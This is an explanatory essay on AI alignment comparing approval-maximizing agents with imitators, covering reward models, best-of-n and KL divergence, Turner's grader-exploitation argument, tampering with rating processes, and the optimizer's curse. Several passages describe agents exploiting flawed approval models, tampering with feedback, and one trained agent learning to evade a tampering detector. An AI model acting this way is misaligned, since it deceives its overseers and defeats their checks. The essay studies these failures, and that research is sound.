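# Maximizing predicted approval versus imitating a human: which agent finds actions its overseer would reject?

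## The two agents and how each is trained

Developers can tie an AI system's behaviour to human judgement in two ways. An *approval maximizer* takes the action it predicts a human would rate highest. An *imitator* predicts what a human would do in its place and does that. In both cases, the *overseer* is the human, alone or with helpers, whose judgement should guide the system. The choice between the two agents matters in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because they may behave differently when their predictions are imperfect. The argument is that the approval maximizer will find unusual actions that it wrongly predicts a human would rate as excellent, while the imitator will propose only what a person might have done anyway.

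The difference between the two agents shows when a user asks a chatbot, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Each possible reply counts as an action. The question comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, and is the running example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of how developers train such models.

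An imitator has learned from replies that people wrote. Most of those people would name Cyril Ramaphosa if asked who the president of South Africa is. A few might still name Jacob Zuma, who left office in 2018, and the imitator will make that mistake about as often as people in the group do.

An approval maximizer relies on an *approval model*, a learned model that predicts how highly the overseer would rate any reply. Machine-learning researchers usually call it a reward model. The agent compares replies by their predicted ratings and sends the one with the highest score. With a good approval model, that reply is a clear and correct sentence. But the search also covers replies that nobody would write. If the approval model had learned to associate caution with quality, the highest-scoring reply might be a page of disclaimers that never names a president, which the overseer would reject at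 a glance.

A reply's *predicted approval* is the score the approval model gives it, and its *actual approval* is the rating the overseer would give it. An *adversarial action* is one, like the page of disclaimers, that the approval model rates far higher than the overseer would and that the agent reached because of that error. The term does not imply any intent to deceive.

### Christiano's definitions

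The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the approval maximizer in 2014, under the name "approval-directed agent". His essay, available as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Before acting, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, averaged over Arthur's uncertainty about what Hugh would say.

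Hugh's long deliberation is hypothetical, and in practice Hugh may rate almost nothing. The proposal is attractive because the imagined Hugh can use assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, and can spend hours on a decision that Arthur must make in a second. Arthur's choices therefore depend entirely on an estimate of Hugh's rating. Christiano considered several ways of producing one. In the easiest case, Arthur has a question-answering system and asks it, for each action, what number between 0 and 1 Hugh would settle on after a few hours. In a harder case, Arthur has only the ratings that Hugh occasionally enters as examples, and Arthur's model has to predict the rest.

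Present practice is much closer to learning from examples. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, explains that a human cannot evaluate all of a capable agent's plans, because the agent would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. A learned substitute has to replace the overseer, and Byrnes asks what happens when that substitute "comes apart from the ground truth".

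Christiano called the imitator a "copycat". Arbital's *Against mimicry* defines it as an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Because a person is never literally in an AI system's situation, Christiano imagined the user operating the system by remote control, with outputs in the same format as the system's own. The copycat predicts the user's next output from the machine's sensor readings. If a task is too hard for an unaided person, another AI system can help the user, and the copycat imitates the pair. The copycat was attractive for safety because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", but Christiano concluded that real imitation training does not guarantee this.

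Another essay by Christiano, on Arbital, puts the two definitions side by side with slightly different wording. Its imitation learner takes the action that the user would *tell* it to take. The new wording makes a difference only when people would order something that they would not do themselves.

### Training an imitator

An imitator assigns a probability to every action it might take in a given situation. Training adjusts its parameters to make recorded human actions more probable. For a language model, the recorded action is a text, represented as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Liu and colleagues describe training as minimizing the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to a recorded text.

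Suppose 100 people answered the question about South Africa: 90 named Ramaphosa, 8 said they did not know and 2 named Zuma. The average of −ln p is lowest when the model assigns these replies probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. To act, the imitator draws a reply at random with those probabilities. Judgements of quality affect the imitator only through the choice of whose replies to record.

### Training an approval model

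Approval models usually learn from comparisons, because people find it much easier to choose between two replies than to write an ideal one. PRISM contains such a comparison for the South African question. An older model, Flan-T5-XXL, replied "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check the latest sources. The human preferred GPT-4's reply.

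To build the approval model, developers typically take a pretrained language model, remove its final output layer and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number. That number is the score r of a reply. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a human prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

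Two replies with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of 2 points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible. If the model gave GPT-4's reply a 2-point lead, the loss (the negative log of the probability of the human's choice) is only −ln 0.88 = 0.13. If the human had picked "Jacob Zuma" instead, the loss would have been 2.13, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other.

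The formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same request. A single comparison also doesn't show why the human chose as they did. GPT-4's reply was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the approval model has to learn from many other pairs which of these features led the human to prefer it.

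The model also learns to predict less considered judgments than Christiano had in mind. Hugh thought for a long time before giving a rating, while the labels in a preference dataset record what annotators chose in the time they had.

### Optimizing against the approval model

An approval model only scores actions, so something else has to search for the ones that score highly. The search normally starts from a *reference policy*. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and the reference policy is usually a language model that developers have already trained on human examples, so it is also a kind of imitator.

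The simpler way to search is *best-of-n*. The reference policy writes n replies to the same request, the approval model scores them all, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters do not change. A larger n makes the search more thorough.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes replies to a batch of requests and the approval model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) then shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring replies become more probable. The next batch comes from the altered policy, so each round begins where the last one stopped. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that training maximizes

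average predicted approval − τ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty and KL is a measure of how far the policy has moved.

### KL divergence

KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, where P/Q is the ratio of an outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

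Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work through a case with two outcomes. Let the reference policy give a good reply and a bad one with probability ½ each, and let the approval model score the good one higher. Best-of-2 returns the bad reply only when both draws are bad, so the probabilities become ¾ and ¼. The divergence from the reference policy is

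¾ ln(¾ ÷ ½) + ¼ ln(¼ ÷ ½) ≈ 0.13 nats

Researchers had long used a general formula for best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, as if it were exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. It comes close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same reply twice, which is a fair assumption for long answers and a poor one for a question that most people answer with a name. In the two-reply case the true divergence can never exceed ln 2, however large n becomes:

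| n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | True KL with two equally likely replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 |
| 60,000 | 10.002 | 0.693 |

At n = 1,000, the divergence is about 5.9 nats, so a reply that best-of-1,000 returns is typically about 370 times as probable under best-of-1,000 as under the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also found that divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n under best-of-n, but grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in their reinforcement learning runs without a penalty.

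KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The difference is small in the example above, where KL(reference ‖ best-of-2) is 0.14 instead of 0.13, but it grows quickly with n. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives n − 1 − ln n as the bound in the reverse direction. At n = 1,000, this is about 992 nats, compared with 5.9 for KL(best-of-n ‖ reference). The reverse figure is so large because it averages over what the reference policy would write, and best-of-1,000 makes nearly all of that extremely improbable.

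The two kinds of training use opposite directions of the KL divergence. Imitation training raises the probability of recorded human actions, which amounts to reducing KL(human ‖ imitator), an average over what humans do. The KL penalty in reinforcement learning is an average over what the optimized policy does.

### How current language models combine the two

Almost every chatbot is a mix of the two agents. In the pipeline that Liu and colleagues describe, a model first learns by imitation, predicting the next token of a very large body of text and then reproducing high-quality human demonstrations. Developers next train an approval model on comparisons and use reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty, to push the imitator towards higher scores.

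Some developers vary this training by replacing the human annotators with another language model. Others use direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy from the comparisons without fitting a separate approval model. For mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer, that check can replace the approval model. Best-of-n is also still used, generally when the model is answering. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes it as widely used but notes that it can exploit the approval model's weaknesses.

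### Two different errors

An approval maximizer can choose a bad action because the approval model mispredicts the overseer's rating or because the overseer misjudges the action. Showing the action to the overseer distinguishes the two cases. A low rating means the approval model was wrong, and a high rating means it predicted correctly but the overseer misjudged the action.

The argument against approval maximizers is mainly about the approval model's error. Some error is unavoidable because noise in the human labels and randomness in training both make a learned reward model an imperfect proxy for what users want, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). Liu and colleagues write the true value of a reply as its learned score plus an error term. An adversarial action is then one whose error term is large and negative, so its score far exceeds its true value.

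An agent that perfectly predicts its overseer's ratings can still act badly if the ratings are wrong. Christiano concedes in his Arbital essay that Hugh, the overseer, might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximizing his approval might find and take those actions. The way Hugh assigns ratings can also do harm. Suppose Arthur, the agent, thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Arthur has predicted Hugh correctly, but Hugh should have given a very bad rating to driving onto an unsafe bridge and taken only a little off the rating for needless caution.

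Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback only to *appear* to grasp a ball. The people giving feedback approved of what they saw, so even a perfect model of their approval would have rewarded the trick. Gao and colleagues deliberately exclude this problem from their experiments. They use a fixed model as the overseer and treat its scores as the truth, which isolates the mismatch between an approval model and the overseer whose approval it predicts.

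## The argument, premise by premise

The case for expecting an approval maximizer, but not an imitator, to find adversarial actions rests on five premises:

1. The approval model is wrong about some actions.
2. The agent has so many possible actions that the approval model greatly overrates some of them.
3. The agent's search is strong enough to reach those actions.
4. The actions it reaches are bad, and not just slightly worse than their scores suggest.
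5. An imitator is under no pressure towards such actions.

If the first four premises are true, the approval maximizer will do things its overseer would reject. If the fifth is also true, that is a reason to prefer an imitator. Each premise can fail, depending on the system.

### What would make each premise false

An approval model makes no errors if its designers can write down in advance exactly what deserves a high rating. If it gives a score of 1 to sitting on a certain chair and chewing gum in a certain way, and 0 to everything else, an agent that maximizes the score will do exactly that. Alex Turner, the alignment researcher who wrote the fullest version of the argument in 2022, accepts this exception but thinks it has little value, because people want AI systems to find good actions they could not have specified themselves. A proof checker is a more useful exception, since it can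 confirm a proof nobody could have written in advance, but it works because a proof's validity does not depend on what happens in the world. A learned approval model has to extend a limited number of human judgements to actions nobody has rated, and it will get some of them wrong.

The second premise fails when there are few possible actions. If a customer-service system can choose only among ten prepared replies, the overseer can rate all ten and the developers can correct every error. Turner concedes that the problem "should be pretty tame" in a small action space, but he expects serious trouble once an action can be something like a three-paragraph text. A reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^1,410 forms, nearly all of them gibberish that no overseer has rated.

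A model could score a large number of actions and make only small errors. Turner expects large errors because open-ended actions offer more ways to influence a judge. A position in the video game Dota 2 could hardly disturb someone into giving it an absurdly high rating, but a real situation could do so by playing on that person's particular insecurities. Capping the scores does not solve the problem. If the maximum score is 1, some good actions may receive it, but Turner thinks that many bad ones would too, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the good ones.

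The rarer adversarial actions are, the stronger a search has to be to find them. If one in a million of the reference policy's replies is adversarial, best-of-100 will sample at least one on about 1 in 10,000 requests. With n = 60,000, the largest value that Gao and colleagues tried, it will do so on about 6% of requests. An agent that understood how its approval model worked could construct the action that the model overrates most, without relying on chance to find it.

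An overrated action that the search reaches may still be good. The highest-scored action usually deserves less than its score, for statistical reasons that the next section explains, but a reply that scores 9 and deserves 7 may still be the best one available. The fourth premise requires a shortfall large enough that the overseer would have preferred an ordinary action. Turner gives an example from his own work in which this premise is false. If he is grumpy when he considers one of three research directions, he may pick the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him.

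The last premise holds for an imitator that draws its actions at random from its predictions, because a high score from an approval model does not make any action more likely. It no longer holds if the developers have the imitator search for the *most* human-like action, because the search maximizes human-likeness as if it were an approval score. A participant in the debate over Turner's argument gave the example of a language model writing a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Sampling should produce a reasonable essay, but a search for the single most probable text might return "good good good" repeated to the end. There are so many natural essays that each one is extremely improbable, while repetitive text, once begun, has few likely continuations other than more repetition.

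The premise would also be false if imitation training produced a system with aims of its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator would threaten human extinction, including one Christiano made in 2016. But an imitator under no pressure towards an action may still take it, either through a prediction error or because a human would have done the same.

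### Turner's two children

Turner describes AI designs in which an "actor" proposes plans and a "grader" evaluates them. An approval maximizer fits this description, with the approval model as the grader. To show what he thinks is wrong with this design, he imagines a mother whose son is goofing off at school and who can change what the boy cares about. She could turn him into "evaluation-child", who cares about doing whatever she would *evaluate* as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who cares about working hard and behaving well.

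Evaluation-child has a mental model of his mother. For each plan he thinks of, the model predicts the consequences, gives one rating for hard work and another for good behaviour, and adds the two. He chooses the plan with the highest total. At first he behaves just like value-child, and the mother is relieved in either case.

As evaluation-child gets a little smarter, he notices his mother's crush on the gym teacher. His model of her rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he spends more time there and less on his work. Later he works out her whole procedure for evaluating plans. He discovers that if he writes a strange sequence of symbols on an unused blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns 10 million, where a good plan used to get 8 or 9. If he became superintelligent, his behaviour would have nothing to do with school, and he could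 recite an argument so persuasive that the model returned the largest number it could represent.

Value-child also makes plans and predicts their consequences, but he discards any plan that he predicts won't have him working hard. In a longer version of the story, he meets friends before class who are talking about the game Fortnite. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming through mathematics, so he makes an excuse and walks away. He has no interest in writing the symbols on the blackboard because doing so isn't hard work.

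Turner concludes that a capable approval maximizer will actively look for adversarial actions, because they score highest by the only standard it applies. He expects a superintelligent agent to exploit its grader even on simple tasks, such as making diamonds, petting dogs or moving a single strawberry. He puts about 95% on the prediction that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% on the same prediction for a grader that is reasonably smarter than the agent. Both figures are his personal judgement.

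The story mixes two kinds of error. The crush is the mother's own bias, and she might really approve of the extra time in the gym, in which case her son has predicted her correctly. The blackboard is an adversarial action only if she would reject it when she saw it. Value-child is also not an imitator, since he does not predict what another pupil would do and may do things no pupil has ever done. Turner's argument therefore supports the premises about the approval maximizer but gives no direct support to the one about imitators.

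### Wanting high scores and being trained on them

Turner applies his argument only to agents that aim at high evaluations when they make decisions, not to every agent trained with evaluations. If developers reward an agent each time it touches a diamond, the rewards strengthen whatever habits of thought led it to the diamond. The trained agent may care about diamonds and be indifferent to rewards. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but the argument would apply to him only if his sole goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as the most fun.

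This distinction matters for current language models. A chatbot trained against an approval model may not aim for high scores, in which case Turner's argument does not cover it. The premise about search can still hold, because the training algorithm does the searching. Whenever the policy writes a reply that the approval model overrates, the algorithm makes similar replies more likely, whatever the chatbot's goals are. The algorithm can only reinforce replies that the policy produces, so it should find the errors that are easier to reach first, whereas Turner's superintelligent child could go straight to the blackboard without finding those errors first.

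### Shah's and Dai's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thinks Turner asks too much of the approval model. It only has to be robust enough that the particular agent facing it cannot exploit its remaining errors, not right about every possible action. Shah also thinks the model could be given much more than a finished plan. If the plan is to synthesize a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the sequence alone may reveal nothing, but the agent's reasoning for choosing it could make the purpose obvious. A good approval model would also reject any plan to make the agent much more intelligent without improving the approval model to match.

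Turner had already considered improving the planner and the evaluator together. Supporters of this approach usually say that evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one. Turner replies that this is no longer true when the planner knows how the evaluator works and designs plans to defeat it. He suspects that a human-level planner who only wanted a high rating could defeat even a human-level judge. Shah has identified a condition under which the premise about search is false, but Turner doubts that anyone can meet it. Experiments that vary the strength of the search and the size of the approval model can test this for present systems, but not for the superintelligent ones Turner has in mind.

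Shah also objects that Turner compares a flawed approval model with a child whose values are already right. The mother could easily end up with "almost-value-child", who values doing difficult things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, if developers want an agent to make diamonds but once mistakenly reward it for producing a *picture* of diamonds, it may come to value pictures of diamonds and would then pursue them with all its intelligence.

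Turner answers that values tolerate small errors much better than evaluations do. He describes a person's fondness for candy as thousands of small influences on their decisions, such as salivating at the word "candy" when hungry. A person who lost that one influence would still like candy. But if an approval model greatly overrates one plan out of all possible plans, that single error can determine what the agent does. When Turner made the same point about an agent that values diamonds, Shah replied that he was concerned about an agent with the wrong value, not one whose value has a few parts missing.

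A defender of Turner's view then argued that an approval maximizer needs more to go right. Its developers must make it care about the evaluations and also make the evaluations impossible to exploit, while developers of a value-driven agent only have to give it the right value. Shah thinks both tasks depend on judging the agent's plans correctly, because developers who can't tell a diamond from a picture of one will reward the wrong thing during training and instil the wrong value. He admits that this argument is loose. He suggests that evaluations 80% of the way to a full solution might be good enough to instil a value, while an approval maximizer might need more than 99%. A gap of that size would largely vindicate Turner, but nobody in the exchange had a way to measure it.

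Shah's point is weaker against an imitator. An imitator's developers record what people do and train the system to predict it, so they don't have to judge whether its plans are good. They still have to choose whom to record, and the system may learn something slightly different from the recorded behaviour.

Wei Dai, who also took part in the debate, compared the approval model to people who give out charitable grants. Funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, read many proposals, some of them written to exploit the funders' judgement. The funders know this and try to make their evaluation harder to exploit, and nobody concludes that grantmaking is doomed. Turner agrees that they should do this, because the world already contains people who seek status and power. But someone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to include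 components whose only aim was to impress the funders, especially if those components might become clever enough to write out the funders' decision procedure as code.

Dai and Turner also disagreed about better overseers. Turner imagined enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years before rating it, and argued that some plan would still damage their thinking and make them give it a huge rating. Dai said that in their place he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate the plan safely, he would return an error without looking at it. Turner was not persuaded that anything less than a perfectly robust procedure would be safe. Dai's precaution also protects only the overseers. An approval maximizer acts on a prediction of their rating, and a faulty model could predict a high rating for a plan they would have refused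 to open.

Dai's most damaging point is that people reach terrible ideas without maximizing any score. They invent cults and destructive ideologies, often while sincerely trying to answer hard questions. An AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search through as many ideas as a society does, and could find as many dangerous ones. Turner said this made him think dangerous thoughts were more common than he had assumed. He had also accepted that value-child could read some popular neuroscience, ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working, and die. His defence is that value-child would want to avoid the mistake if he foresaw it, while evaluation-child is looking for mistakes of this kind. Value-child should therefore go wrong less often, but that doesn't make him safe, or an imitator of humans, which will sometimes follow people into their bad ideas.

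### Christiano's defence of approval-direction

Christiano expected approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". In his Arbital essay he supposes that Hugh, the overseer, feels apathetic and evaluates proposed actions only superficially. Arthur, the agent, would then behave lackadaisically rather than aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, as an agent with the wrong goal might. Hugh would soon notice the problem unless he had approved of actions that concealed it. Christiano expects a similarly mild failure if Arthur is smarter than Hugh thinks. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the only downside is that some of his intelligence is wasted, which trial and error could fix.

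Turner quotes this last claim to reject it. He expects a smart agent with a rich set of actions to use its extra intelligence to find adversarial ones. The example of the apathetic overseer doesn't settle the matter. If Hugh gives nearly everything the same middling rating, Arthur has little to maximize and will drift. But a superficial judge may give top marks to anything that looks impressive at a glance, and then a harder search will find more impressive-looking actions. Whether the agent fails gracefully depends on which actions get the highest scores, and that can't be inferred from a low average quality of ratings.

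Christiano also proposed a way to prevent the search itself. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur must make many internal decisions about what to calculate and which options to consider. If he makes them to maximize his final rating, he might search for Hugh's mistakes. He could instead choose each internal step because Hugh would approve of *that step*. Hugh would not approve of a step such as "look for an action that I would misjudge", so Arthur would not search for errors in Hugh's ratings to exploit.

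The proposal challenges the premise about search without requiring a perfect approval model. It also replaces one choice from an enormous space with many choices from small ones, where Turner concedes the problem is mild. But Arthur still relies on predicted approval at every step. An approval model that is wrong about internal steps could approve a harmful line of thought, and small errors might add up over thousands of steps.

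The proposal also requires developers to shape how the agent makes decisions internally. Christiano contrasts this with a search that treats possible agents as black boxes and selects them by their behaviour, which would give developers no control over how the selected agent worked inside. An agent that maximized reported approval in every test might not do so elsewhere, just as many humans choose not to reproduce even though evolution selected them for reproduction. Christiano found such a search worrying but unlikely. Reinforcement learning that scores only finished replies has some of the same weakness, because the reward does not depend on how the policy produced the reply.

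### Systems that can manipulate a person but not imitate one

Christiano later compared the two agents in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He wrote that maximizing approval seems best for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to be able to fool the user, and that imitation seems best for very powerful reasoners, which can reproduce human behaviour successfully. A weak reasoner would imitate poorly because it can't do what the human does, while a powerful one searching for approval might find ways to fool the overseer.

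Christiano worries that real systems are likely to surpass people in some respects and fall short in others, so a system might be able to manipulate a user before it can imitate one. This is plausible because imitating a person well requires matching them at everything the task involves, while manipulating them may require finding only one weakness. Such a system would be dangerous as an approval maximizer and useless as an imitator, and telling it to do its best at imitation may not help. Christiano's example, which a later section discusses, is a robot that stacks blocks less reliably than its human teacher.

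He proposed a compromise in which the human makes the task easier to imitate, set up as a game for three players. Hugh, the human, and Arthur, the agent, each perform a task, such as writing an explanation of a certain quality. Eva, a learned model, sees both outputs and guesses who produced each. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh tries to pass for Arthur while still succeeding at the task, so he looks for methods that Arthur can copy. If the game goes well, Arthur completes the task in a way that Eva can't distinguish from Hugh's.

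Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in the same way. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, Arthur never learns to move, even though each can cross the room. Christiano accepted this loss because Hugh would be the only player choosing actions for their effects in the world, and Hugh was very unlikely to choose a catastrophe. Arthur would also have a reason to avoid catastrophic actions, because they would help Eva identify him.

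But Eva is a learned model too, and Arthur is trying to get a favourable verdict from her. He could find an output that no human would produce but that Eva wrongly attributes to Hugh. This would be an adversarial action that exploits errors in judging human-likeness instead of errors in predicting approval. The game offers some protection because Eva keeps learning from Arthur's latest outputs, but Christiano simply assumes that she can tell success at the task from failure. He noted that experiments with similar games had shown that the two learners need to be kept roughly equal in strength.

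### Tampering with the rating process

An agent can also get a high rating by interfering with the rating process. It might alter the stored number, threaten the overseer or change what the overseer likes. Alignment researchers call this *tampering*, whereas an adversarial action leaves the process alone. Turner states that his argument does not depend on tampering. The grader could be a prediction of how Albert Einstein would rate a plan, and nobody can tamper with Einstein.

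The distinction matters because one partial remedy for tampering does not address adversarial actions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed this remedy from Christiano's idea in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. Their agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the overseer about the other, and trains only on the answer.

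Suppose an agent can collect apples, which the overseer rates at 1, or press a button, which the overseer rates at 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the next rating. An ordinary agent receives ratings for the action it has just taken, so it gets 1 for apples and 10 for the button, and it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent instead asks about a separately drawn action, and that it presses the button 20% of the time. The bonus arrives in 20% of cases whichever action the agent asks about, so it adds an average of 2 to both ratings. The agent now receives, on average, 3 for apples and 2 for the button. Apples still rate 1 higher, as they did without the bonus, so the agent learns to collect them.

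Uesato and colleagues prove that this works on average whenever tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action the agent asks about. They acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition. For example, an assistant that gradually shifted its user's taste toward flattery would raise the ratings of flattering replies more than those of other replies.

The experiments tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The feedback passes through a "register", a pair of blocks whose distance apart encodes a number, and the agent can push the blocks. The table gives results for agents that all used policy gradients, a family of learning algorithms, along with two points of comparison.

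| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval for the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that bypass the register | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. The standard agent maximized its total future reward, so it had a reason to set up opportunities to tamper. The approval agents considered only the rating for the current action, and they tampered when they came across a register on the way to the apples. Decoupling then lowered the tampering rate to that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

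Decoupling does not correct a mistaken approval score. In the experiments, the approval came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards, and their proofs assume that the user gives accurate approval. A decoupled agent learns to take the action with the highest approval score, so if that score is wrong, it will take the overrated action without touching any blocks.

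Another of their tests shows what can happen when the error is in a learned model. They trained a neural network to detect tampering, and it caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. They then penalized a standard agent whenever the detector indicated tampering, and ended the episode if the detector rated tampering more than 50% likely. The agent learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and escaped the detector in 46%.

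### The overseer inside the agent

Byrnes's 2026 restatement of approval-direction shows how a design that prevents tampering comes to depend on a learned model. He starts from a comparison Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent that tries to maximize the output of its utility function may rewrite the function to return a higher number. One solution is to have the *current* function evaluate each plan before the agent acts. A plan to rewrite the function then scores low, because it does nothing the current function values.

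Approval-direction applies the same solution to a human. An agent that tries to obtain high ratings in the future may deceive or brainwash the person who will give them. If that person instead evaluates the plan before the agent acts, a plan to brainwash them gets a low score. This protection works only if the person actually evaluates the plan. In practice a learned substitute has to do it, and the substitute may diverge from the real overseer. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the overseer, but it has a reason to choose whatever the substitute overrates.

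Byrnes adds that the overseer may not understand the action being scored. An AI system inventing advanced nanotechnology might consider exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up to sound incomprehensible. The overseer doesn't know what it means, so there is no informed opinion for the substitute to predict, but the substitute will produce a score anyway. If the agent rejects everything unfamiliar, it becomes much less useful, and if it doesn't, it acts on scores that are little better than guesses.

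Byrnes finds some encouragement in human pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, and Hugh prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval later by tricking him into believing that Alex is honest. But Alex imagines a Hugh who is appalled by the plan *now*, so he will usually drop it. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a learned substitute can guide an intelligent agent away from deceiving the real person. It is much weaker evidence about adversarial actions, because Alex isn't searching through millions of plans for the one that his imagined Hugh would like best.

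Dai asked Byrnes what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good, since nothing in the arrangement provides feedback. Byrnes answered that he was describing something brains can do and had no plan for building a safe system from it.

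## Why the highest-scored action is likely to be misjudged

An action can get the highest score because it is the best one available or because the approval model overrates it. Usually both are partly true, so an agent that picks the highest-scored action tends to pick an overrated one, even if the model is right on average. Sometimes the agent only gains less than predicted, and sometimes the action is a disaster, depending on how the model's errors are distributed and how many actions the agent compares.

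### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the problem for analysts who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. In its simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option will overestimate its value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options the expected overestimate is about 2.0, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

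The disappointment shrinks when the options differ substantially, because a much better option can score highest without a lucky error. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They explained in a 2007 correction that a faulty simulation had produced some of their figures. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of the originally published 0.22. It falls to 0.07 when the values are three standard deviations apart.

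An approval maximizer using best-of-n scores many replies that one policy wrote to the same request. Most of them will be about equally good, so the approval model's errors strongly affect which one gets the highest score.

### A thousand actions with ordinary errors

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions. Their true values, meaning the ratings the overseer would give them, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The approval model's score for each action is its true value plus an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a variance of 2, and the highest of the 1,000 averages about 4.6.

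Value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's score. Its true value is therefore about 2.3. In general, if the true values have mean m and variance V, and the errors have mean 0 and variance E, then

expected true value = m + [V / (V + E)] × (score − m)

The fraction in brackets is the *shrinkage factor*. It is ½ here, and it approaches 1 as the model becomes more accurate.

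The highest-scored action is usually worth less than its score, but it is still a good choice. A random action is worth 0 on average, and a perfect approval model would have found one worth about 3.2. The chance that the highest-scored action is worse than an average one is only about one in a thousand. Even a very poor model, with an error variance of 9, would do better than choosing at random. Its highest score would average about 10.3, and the action with that score would be worth about 1.0 on average. With errors like these, searching harder never lowers the expected true value, so the optimizer's curse alone does not show that an approval maximizer will do things its overseer would reject.

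Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that combines each estimate with prior knowledge. Here, that means applying the shrinkage formula. This corrects the agent's expectations, but it can change the agent's choice only when the error variances differ between actions. Suppose a familiar reply scores 3 with an error variance of 1, while a strange reply scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The formula gives 1.5 for the familiar reply and 0.8 for the strange one, so the agent should send the familiar one. This would be a useful defence against unusual actions, but the agent would have to know how unreliable the approval model is on replies unlike any in its training data.

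### One bad action in ten thousand

Now suppose one candidate in 10,000 has a score of +8 and a true value of −10, and the rest are as before. An ordinary action scores above 8 only about once in 130 million draws, so best-of-n almost always picks the rare action when it is among the candidates. The table shows the effect of drawing more candidates.

| Candidates drawn | Chance of choosing the rare action | Average predicted approval | Average actual approval |
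|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.1 | −5.3 |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 8.0 | −10.0 |
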